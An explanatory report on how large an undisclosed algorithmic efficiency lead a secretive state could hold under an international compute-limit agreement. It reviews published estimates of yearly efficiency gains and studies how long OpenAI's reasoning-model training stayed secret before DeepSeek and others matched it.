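# How large an undisclosed algorithmic lead a secretive AI developer could hold

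## What is an undisclosed algorithmic lead, and why does a compute-based bound depend on it?

An undisclosed algorithmic lead is the advantage an AI developer has when its training methods are better than any that are publicly known. Developers build modern AI models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and for more than a decade, running more calculations has dependably produced more capable models. Better methods also produce more capable models, and they do so with the same chips. If a developer keeps its methods secret, outsiders cannot tell from the chips alone how capable its model is.

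The problem is most acute when one state has to judge another. Suppose two rival states agree to limit the computing used to train any single AI model. Inspectors visit the second state's data centres, check its records and confirm how much computing went into training its largest model. The first state now wants a worst-case bound, meaning the highest capability its rival could plausibly have achieved with that much computing.

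Agreements of this kind exist only as proposals. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes one that would prohibit training above a set amount of computing and gather AI chips into monitored data centres. But regulators already use compute thresholds within their own jurisdictions. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends training compute as a practical measure because a developer can calculate it easily and estimate it before training starts, and an outside party, such as the firm renting out the chips, can check it without learning trade secrets.

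Checking a hostile state's compute figure is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the job into confirming that the declared uses of AI chips were as described and confirming that there are no undeclared uses, for instance in a hidden data centre. Even if both succeed, Baker and colleagues point out, a state could be sure that a model took fewer than some number of operations and still need a separate analysis to know whether that limit addresses the danger that worries it. An exact count of operations would not show how well the rival used them, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification.

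### The quantities involved

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). One NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed, according to Heim and Koessler. The standard approximation for a model's training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) use it for the 809 models in their data in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* By this formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP, which is roughly what 4,000 A100s would perform in three months at their rated speed.

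Declared compute is the training compute that a developer reports or that inspectors have confirmed. Training starts with a long stage called pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, followed by refinements known as post-training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning, a common refinement, usually took around 1% as much compute when they wrote. But they also cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, a gain that barely shows in the declared total.

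Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines it equivalently as the compute needed for a given level of performance. The research group Epoch AI gives an example in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as the company's much older GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading because Epoch AI attributes much of the improvement over the years to better training data, so a secret recipe for preparing data counts as much as a secret algorithm.

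The efficiency multiplier is the compute that the best public methods would need to match a given model, divided by the compute actually used to train it. If a rival trained its model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and public methods would need 10^26 FLOP to get the same capability, the multiplier is 5.

Effective compute is training compute times that multiplier, which is 10^26 FLOP in the example. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018.

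The first state wants to know its rival's effective compute, which tracks capability much better than a raw count of operations. A treaty written in terms of effective compute would also not become outdated as methods improved. But outsiders can hardly measure it. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now, because verifying it may require access to the model and to proprietary information, and because a developer could deliberately make its model underperform on the tests. Their advice concerns companies under domestic law. A state facing a secretive rival has even less information, so it has to assume a multiplier on raw compute.

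### From years to a multiplier

It is hard to judge directly whether a hidden multiplier of 5 is reasonable. Stating the lead in years and then converting it to a multiplier helps, because there are records of how long technical secrets have lasted.

Let g be the yearly gain in efficiency: after one year of public progress, reaching a fixed capability takes 1/g as much compute as before. After two years it takes 1/g². A developer with a lead of L years already has the methods that the public will have L years from now. Its efficiency multiplier M is then

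M = g^L

and its effective compute is its declared compute times g^L.

If g = 3, the lead is one year, and the declared compute is 10^25 FLOP, then the multiplier is 3 and the effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The multiplier grows exponentially with the length of the lead, so it would be about 1.7 for six months and 9 for two years. It also depends on g. Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60, which would put the effective compute for a one-year lead anywhere between 3 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

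The drafters of an agreement would use the formula in reverse, to calculate a compute limit from a capability limit. Suppose they want to keep everyone below the capability that public methods reach at 10^26 FLOP. If they think a secretive party might have a multiplier of 3, they have to set the limit at about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and this lower limit also restricts honest parties.

Only methods the public lacks contribute to L. A rival that trains very efficiently with published techniques has no undisclosed lead, because the public baseline already includes them. Forecasts of AI progress often treat all efficiency gains as shared. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) does so, but calls this a simplification, since a leading company may be able to keep some innovations from spreading. Mertens and colleagues statistically separate progress common to all developers from advantages specific to each.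 The size of the secret part is disputed. *How useful is the information you get*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that AI companies do not have much secret technique, because open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) are not far behind closed ones despite less compute and worse data. This is decent evidence about companies that sell access to their models, but weaker evidence about a state programme that shows its models to no one.

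A single multiplier is a simplification, because some improvements raise efficiency more in large models than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design it displaced. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If a rival's secret improvement is of this kind, a multiplier estimated on small models will be too low for the rival's largest model. A multiplier can also be too high. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that algorithmic progress may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it makes new ones possible. A secret method that lets a rival rebuild last year's best model with a third of the compute may not, at full compute, produce a model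 as good as tripling the compute would. For a worst-case bound, underestimating the multiplier is the more serious error, since it makes the bound too low.

### The life of a secret method

Choosing L requires estimating how long a developer can remain the only one with a method. This period has two parts. The time held secret runs from the day the method first works inside the developer to the first public sign that it exists. The reproduction time runs from that sign to the day the first outside group matches the result.

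Suppose a laboratory gets a new training method working in January and releases a product built on it in September, and a competitor matches it the following March. The time held secret is eight months and the reproduction time is six, so the laboratory had the method to itself for fourteen months.

Most of the evidence covers only the last six. Outsiders know when a system was released, but rarely when it first worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and that several laboratories followed OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, within months. Both intervals are measured from the release. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, the models behind the best-known AI products each spend months in internal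 use before release, which the public cannot see. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, identify systems used only inside companies as an area where public knowledge is especially limited.

A developer that releases nothing delays reproduction of its work and also removes a reason for competitors to attempt it. Once one laboratory releases a breakthrough, others know it is possible and put effort into repeating it, an effect Epoch AI compares to the four-minute mile. Without a release, the secret ends only if somebody leaks or steals it, or if an outside group finds the same idea independently. Reproduction times of a few months, however well documented, are therefore little evidence of how long a silent developer could stay ahead.

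Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) add in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that methods differ in how much outsiders can learn about them from the finished product. Some training tricks leave no detectable trace, while others are obvious from the product, and their example of the latter is the reasoning model. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics or code, and the model learns to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Users can see that the model does this, but not how the developer trained it.

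Other techniques are only partly hidden. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and routes each token through only a few of them, so it needs less compute than its total size would suggest. Outsiders can sometimes guess that a model uses this architecture from how fast it responds. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, counted in tokens. A company whose model has an unusually long context window will advertise the length but can still keep the method secret.

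L depends on how much compute a developer's secrets save, not just on how old the oldest one is. If a developer keeps a technique secret for five years, and the technique cuts its training compute by a sixth, the multiplier is 1.2 throughout. At g = 3, that equals about two months of public progress. To be a full five years ahead, the developer would have to withhold all its improvements for that long and find them at least as quickly as the public does. A worst-case bound assumes that the developer does this, which is one reason to treat the bound as an upper limit rather than a forecast.

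### A lead in method and a lead in capability

When people ask how far one AI developer is behind another, they usually mean capability lag, the number of months since the leading models reached the level of the follower's current best model. This lag is comparatively easy to measure when both sides release their models, but it is an unreliable estimate of L because capability also depends on compute and data. A lag can therefore arise without any secret methods.

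Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. With g = 3, the leaders' effective compute grows twelvefold a year. At that rate, a follower that knows all the leaders' methods but has a tenth of their compute lags by about eleven months (log 10 / log 12 = 0.93 years). An observer who attributed the whole lag to secret technique would wrongly infer that the leaders had nearly a year of hidden methods.

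The reverse case is more worrying for the state setting a bound. A developer that matches the leaders with a tenth of their compute has no capability lag, but it has a multiplier of 10 relative to them. If its methods are secret and the leaders' methods are the best the public has, its lead is slightly over two years at g = 3. It would move ahead of the leaders if it got more chips, but until then its advantage stays latent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly argue that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out.

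Distillation further complicates the comparison. It means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on capability without revealing how the stronger model was made. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and needed about 3% of its training compute. A follower that distils can therefore shorten its capability lag without reducing the leader's lead in methods. The technique needs a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot by itself surpass the best existing systems, as Bengio and colleagues note.

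A state that releases nothing can still distil from its rivals by training a model on their models' outputs, though they have none of its outputs to copy. Its declared compute will leave out the operations used to produce the model it copied. Any developer with access to that model could make the same saving, so the saving belongs in the public baseline. A bound that also counted it as part of the secret lead would count it twice.

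## How much compute is a year of algorithmic progress worth?

A two-year lead is equivalent to having 4 times the compute if the yearly gain g is 2, and 100 times if g is 10. Researchers have estimated g by fitting formulas to data on published models, by looking for later models that match earlier ones with less compute, and by retraining models with old and new methods. Their central estimates range from about 1.6 to 20, partly because they differ in what they count as progress.

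### Fitting a formula to published models

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for language models published between 2012 and 2023 and had enough information to use 231 of them. Each model had a score on one of three standard text datasets. The score reflects the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token.

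Loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters and training data, and a scaling law is a formula for this relationship. A common form is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues added time to this formula by replacing N and D with effective values that grow exponentially with the publication date. A 2020 model therefore counts as if it had more parameters and data than a 2015 model of the same size. The fitted growth rates measure how fast methods improved. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, adding the growth rates of effective N and effective D gives the growth rate of effective compute.

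*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* reports that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Rounded to eight months, this means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, each year, which is the source of the common figure of "3× a year". The interval corresponds to factors of 1.8 to 6.3 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year and credits a 2024 study. That is very probably the same interval, rounded, so it should not count as a second piece of evidence.

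The real uncertainty is larger. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their formula, and the ten that predicted best gave halving times from 1.5 to 17.6 months when pooled, which means the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.6 to 256 each year. For the original estimate, Epoch AI reports an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year after an update to the data.

A deeper problem is that the formula gives every developer the same quality of methods on any given date. This is false, and it rules out secret leads. It can also distort g, because if the developers with the best methods also tend to buy the most compute, the effect of better methods is hard to separate from the effect of more compute. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill, who raised this objection, argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

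The estimate covers pre-training only. It also cannot separate better algorithms from better data.

### Looking for cheaper matches

Loss on a fixed collection of text is a poor guide to what current models can do, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. To address these problems, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale and placed 179 models on it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, with different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Researchers can use such a scale to pick a capability level and see how much compute later models needed to reach it.

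Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls, using ten narrow bands of capability. In each band they took the earliest model with a known compute figure, picked out the later models that each set a new low for compute, and fitted a line through them. The yearly reduction in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. One band gave a 3-fold reduction and the next band up gave 400-fold. They call the method "quite unreliable", which is understandable because no band held more than a dozen models and only a few of those set a new low.

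One of their own examples shows how far off such an estimate can be. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain in a month were a trend, it would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million, over a year. A more sensible reading is that the two developers differed in efficiency at about the same time.

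They put more trust in a different calculation. Suppose capability rises with compute as

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is the payoff from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. When a developer trains several sizes of model by the same recipe, b stays fixed and the differences between the models reveal k. Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is then exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

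Because k appears in an exponential, small changes in k have large effects on g. Estimating k from LLaMA 2 alone gives a g of 4 a year, while LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20, and the intervals across the three families range from 1 to 50. Estimating k from all models together lowers g to 2.7, though Ho, Denain and colleagues expect this estimate to be too low because it credits compute with some of the gains from better methods.

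Other recent estimates vary just as widely. Epoch AI's review lists a 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher, based on models that matched earlier ones with less training compute. His best guess is 20× per year, with a range of 2 to 200. The review's own best guess is 10× per year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Anson Ho, who wrote the review and is first author on both studies described so far, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

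In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates of algorithmic progress and arrived at about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. His main input is the compute needed to run a finished model rather than train it. Judging by the prices of open-weight models, the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year after allowing for better hardware. Measuring the compute needed to run a model suits Tadepalli's question, which is how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could support. It fits a bound on training less well, because a developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, which takes more training compute.

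### Retraining with old and new methods

A tenfold gain in efficiency each year is hard to reconcile with the changes developers are known to have made. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so this rate implies a million-fold gain between two models with fairly similar designs. Even the slower rate estimated by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, and they warned that they had not directly observed a gain that large in their data.

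In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

Most components contributed little. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving normalisation from after each layer's main calculation to before it. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Replacing an older optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, with a newer one gave a 1.67-fold gain. A better way of encoding token order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function (the simple non-linear operation inside each layer) gave a 1.17-fold gain. The schedule for changing the size of the training steps made less than a 5% difference.

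The gains from separate components also did not multiply. Reverting four components together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, when the separate results predicted 3.55. From an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the measured gain was 7.9-fold, against a predicted 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component does worse inside a new design than in its original one, so testing components one by one exaggerates the value of each. An analyst who multiplied the published gains of a rival's suspected secret techniques would therefore set the bound too high.

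The small-scale experiments could not test data, tokenisers (which split text into tokens) or mixture-of-experts designs well. Including published estimates for these brought the total to about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold estimate is about 290 times that.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a similar test that also covered datasets. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a representative public training recipe and a representative public dataset. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Together, the newest recipe and dataset improved it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold in total, again well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give.

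They offer several reasons why their rate is below 3. The runs were small, the benchmarks did not cover skills such as coding, and they did not test better tokenisers, synthetic data or newly collected data. They also argue that many changes to model design were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from failing, which would not appear as a compute saving at 10^19 FLOP. On the other hand, careful data filtering may help small models more than large ones, which can absorb poorer text. If so, the 12-fold gain from data would shrink at full scale.

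### Gains that grow with compute

Model size may explain the missing factor of 290. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million, and fitted a curve relating loss to training compute for each architecture. The part of the loss above a floor of 1.9 was proportional to C^−0.093 for the Transformers and C^−0.067 for the LSTMs, where C is training compute. Transformers therefore benefit more from additional compute.

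From these exponents one can work out how the efficiency multiplier changes with scale. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067). Dividing by C gives

M ∝ C^0.39

so each tenfold increase in compute makes the Transformer's advantage about 2.4 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold advantage at one loss and 29-fold at a lower one. At the training budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, they put it at about 77-fold.

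The small changes to components showed almost no such effect, since Transformers with and without them improved at nearly the same rate. The effect did appear when developers changed how they divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised favouring larger models over more data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute at the scale Kaplan and colleagues had tested, but considerably more in larger runs.

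Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 budgets of about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the Transformer multiplied compute efficiency by 352, Chinchilla scaling by 3.7 and everything else they counted by 2.6. Together these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. This closes most of the gap, but it relies on extrapolating the LSTM curve across some five orders of magnitude. When they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and the yearly gain from 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold.

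More recent work suggests that other methods behave the same way. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models, whose gain Gundlach and colleagues had treated as a constant 2-fold. One study found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. By contrast, Forethought also cites a study in which filtering the training data helps small models but eventually harms large ones.

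A secret architecture's advantage could also grow with scale. Suppose a defector reveals test results showing a 3-fold gain in compute efficiency at 10^21 FLOP. If the new design's advantage over the Transformer grows with compute as quickly as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, the gain at 10^25 FLOP would be more than 100-fold. Raising the compute limit in an agreement would therefore also increase the gain from any secret of this kind.

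A fixed compute limit has the opposite effect. Barnett warns that algorithmic progress would force the parties to keep lowering their compute threshold, and could eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a small, unmonitored cluster. Forethought expects this to happen more slowly than a threefold gain in efficiency each year would imply. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, it calculates that efficiency doubled about every 13 months (1.9 times a year) at a constant 10^18 FLOP, compared with every 7 months (3.3 times a year) when compute budgets grew. A developer restricted to small runs may also overlook a method that helps mainly at large scale, because at small scale it looks unremarkable or even worse than the existing one.

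Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The series gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM, but nothing relative to an ordinary Transformer, on their assumption of a constant 2-fold advantage. The Transformer has been public since 2017, so its growing advantage over the LSTM is included in the historical g but can't contribute to a secret lead today. Unless the rival has found another method whose advantage grows as steeply with scale, historical rates of pre-training progress will tend to overstate how much compute a year of secret progress is worth.

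### One large jump and many small steps

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, and Chinchilla scaling for another 16%. At their average rate of 2.1x a year, the gain from the Transformer equals about eight years of progress.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues give the Transformer less weight. They estimated a 7.2-fold gain, with an interval of 3.3 to 46, which they equate to nearly two years of progress. They also cite an older result from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, in which a Transformer matched an earlier translation model with 61 times less compute. If the gain depends on scale, that would explain some of the disagreement. Even by the lowest of these central estimates, this single invention was worth about two years of average progress.

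The formula M = g^L treats all years as equal, but algorithmic gains vary widely from year to year. If the Transformer's inventors had kept it secret for a year, the formula would give them a multiplier of 2.8 at g = 2.8, while Gundlach and colleagues' figures would give them about 77 at the budgets of the time. A developer that kept secret all its discoveries from an uneventful year would have a much smaller lead. Without the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, the remaining gain is 2.6-fold over eleven years, or only about 9% a year. That figure leaves out data, where Patel and Han found gains of around 50% a year, and post-training, but it is still far below the average.

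g = 3 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular year, because a secretive developer will usually have gained less than that, and occasionally much more. There have been too few large jumps to say how often they come. If they come about once a decade, the chance of one in a given two-year period is roughly one in five, and the chance that the secretive developer alone finds it is lower still. If we include reasoning training, which Epoch AI credits with roughly a tenfold gain, the rate may be closer to two a decade. A worst-case bound has to allow for a jump however unlikely it is, and treating the jump as a separate case is clearer than blending it into a yearly average.

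### Why followers' rates are too high for a leader

The very high estimates of g mostly describe how little compute developers need to match a capability level that somebody else has already reached. Followers can distil from the stronger model, and their own figures leave out the compute that went into it. If a follower uses distillation to match last year's best model with a thirtieth of the compute, g appears to be 30, even though nobody has learned to reach that level from scratch with less compute.

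The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on whose models are counted. Mertens and colleagues tracked the least compute that any model needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Between early 2023 and early 2025, this minimum fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. If the fall took the full 26 months, those are rates of about 6-fold and 60-fold a year. In the same data, the efficiency gain shared by all developers was 7.5-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year.

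Distillation may not explain the whole difference. Searching hundreds of models for the one that reaches a given benchmark score with the least compute will also pick up lucky results and models tuned to the test. Neither luck nor tuning helps a leader trying to build a model more capable than any that exists.

Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate for this reason. Including them lowered g from 6 to 5, so in their data the distortion was small, or at least did not push the estimate up. They caution that developers often do not disclose distillation and that some leading models may be partly distilled, so their main estimate may still include some distilled models.

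A secretive leader cannot save compute by copying a stronger model, because no one else has one. It could distil from a larger model of its own, but it would have to train that model first. Inspectors would count that compute if they added up everything used to produce the final model, including the training of any model it learned from. If they checked only the final training run, they would miss it, and the leader would appear far more efficient than it was.

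### Which rate to use

Here are the estimates side by side. Their ranges are not strictly comparable, because some are statistical intervals, some are judgements, and some are the spread between several results.

| Source | Approach | Yearly gain g | Range | Multiplier for a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Retraining with up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 | 2.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to 2023 budgets | 2.1 | 1.8–2.6 | 4 |
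| Tadepalli | Four estimates pooled | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 | 6 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Scaling law with a time term | 2.8 | 1.8–6.3 | 8 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark scale, slope from LLaMA models | 6 | 1–50 | 36 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Cheaper matches | 10 | 2–400 | 100 |
| Epoch AI | Judgement, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 | 100 |

The retraining results are too low for a worst-case bound because they leave out post-training, which can be worth several times the training compute. Rates in the hundreds come from a handful of models and a method that its own users distrust. A factor of 3 per year is a reasonable central assumption, and a factor of 10 is a cautious one that allows for post-training.

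A rate of 10x per year also covers some of the risk of a jump in algorithmic efficiency. Over two years it gives a multiplier of 100. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, that is more than the Transformer was worth at 2017 compute budgets, but less than a third of what it was worth at 2023 budgets.

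## How long did reasoning-model training stay secret?

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Journalists had written about the project behind it ten months earlier, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and its recipe four months after the release. Because of the press leaks, this is a rare case in which outsiders know at least roughly when the method first worked.

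### How the method works

DeepSeek has described its training in much more detail than OpenAI, so its model R1 is easier to follow. During reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem, writing out its working (the chain of thought) before its final answer. A program marks the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) puts the number of these updates in the thousands for R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first experimental version. Its author's own team had normally stopped after hundreds.

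DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each attempt at a problem relative to the model's other attempts at it. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and gets 4 right. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25, and each right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below. The algorithm divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards (0.43 here), then trains the model to make attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. The model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves, because every attempt earns the average reward. GRPO also doesn't need the separate model that an older algorithm, PPO, keeps in memory to estimate how well each attempt is going.

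R1-Zero learned to reason by this method alone, without anyone grading its intermediate steps. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand cleaned-up examples, partly to make its reasoning readable, and later added training stages to make it pleasant to use.

OpenAI's researchers describe something similar. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman recalled waiting a long time to see a language model notice that it was stuck and backtrack. Brown said the team had discussed at length how to produce that behaviour. It then appeared more or less by itself when they tried letting the model think for longer as a baseline.

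### From Q* to o1-preview

The first public sign came on 22 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors*, the technology news site The Information reported that day on an OpenAI breakthrough called Q*, a model able to solve maths problems it had not seen before. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) added that Q* did maths only at the level of grade-school students, but its results had made researchers very optimistic. Reuters could not verify any of this.

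The project resurfaced the following July, when Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) identified Strawberry as the new name for Q*. One source described it as a special kind of post-training and compared it to STaR, a method Stanford researchers published in 2022 in which a model repeatedly generates its own training data. Two other sources had seen demonstrations earlier that year in which the system answered science and maths questions that no commercial model could. When o1-preview came out in September, Metz (2024) reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI had called it Strawberry internally. The link from Q* to o1 therefore rests on two news reports, and no later account has seriously challenged it.

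o1-preview was released 295 days, or 9.7 months, after the first Q* report. Redwood Research rounds this to ten months and counts all of that time as secret.

The leak was already a public sign that the method existed. If secrecy ended with the leak, OpenAI kept the secret for a much shorter time and outsiders took over a year to reproduce the method. Redwood Research's reading is more useful here because nobody could have built anything from the November reports. The period of secrecy and the time outsiders took to reproduce the method add up to the same total under either reading.

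The starting date matters more, and it could be earlier or later. The method must have worked before journalists heard of it. According to a machine-made summary of another interview with Brown, on the site TubeGraph, the model began trying different strategies and correcting itself around October 2023, which would add a month or so. But a system that passes grade-school maths tests is much less capable than o1. The demonstrations Reuters described show that OpenAI had a system well ahead of the market at some point in the first half of 2024, so it may have held a strong version for only a few months before release. The ten months measure how long OpenAI had the idea and knew it was promising.

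OpenAI also ended the secrecy itself by releasing a product. No competitor had forced the secret out by then, so it could have lasted at least ten months.

### When did somebody match it?

DeepSeek (2024) put a preview called R1-Lite online on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview, and advertised it as equal to OpenAI's model on two maths benchmarks. *Reasoning Revealed* reports that R1-Lite scored 52.5% against o1-preview's 44.6% on AIME, a hard American high-school maths exam, and 91.6% against 85.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems. A week after R1-Lite, the Chinese company Alibaba released QwQ, which Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, described as clearly inspired by o1.

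But o1-preview was the weaker of two models that OpenAI described in its September announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The full o1 averaged 74% on AIME, well above R1-Lite. DeepSeek reached o1's level on AIME on 20 January 2025 with R1, which used a different and larger base model. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and 97.3% on MATH, according to figures listed by Epoch AI, compared with 74.4% and 94.8% for o1 in OpenAI's announcement. R1 was still behind on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at 71.5% against 77.3%. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1.

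Early users mostly rated R1 slightly below o1, according to Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test that combined several benchmarks, and found that no open model closed the gap until DeepSeek's May 2025 update, 8.5 months after o1-preview.

Google released its first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, in December 2024, and Anthropic released its first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Those dates may be poor evidence of when either company had the method. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning training within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that is right, an outsider who dated Anthropic's reproduction by its product release would be about five months too late.

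| Event counted as the match | Months after o1-preview | Months after the first Q* report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal version (word of mouth) | 0.5 | 10 |
| R1-Lite matches o1-preview on maths | 2.3 | 12 |
| R1 roughly matches the full o1 | 4.3 | 14 |
| Updated R1 matches on a composite of benchmarks | 8.5 | 18 |

Fourteen months is the best single figure for how long only OpenAI had the method. The full o1 was the result other developers had to beat. R1 came with a published training recipe, so another developer certainly had a working version of the method. The 18-month figure measures capability, and part of it may reflect DeepSeek's smaller computing budget. Starting the count in October 2023 would add about a month to every total.

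### How outsiders worked it out

OpenAI published no paper on how it trained o1, but its announcement revealed a good deal about the method. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to use its chain of thought, and that this took little data. Two graphs showed accuracy on AIME rising steadily, one with more training and the other with more time spent thinking per question. OpenAI also published several complete chains of thought as examples, but otherwise showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Brown later compared withholding the full reasoning to not sharing a model's weights.

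Careful readers could infer most of the method from o1's announcement. *o1 a technical primer* concluded from the wording that o1 had learned, through reinforcement learning, to explore alternatives within its chain of thought, without running a separate search program.

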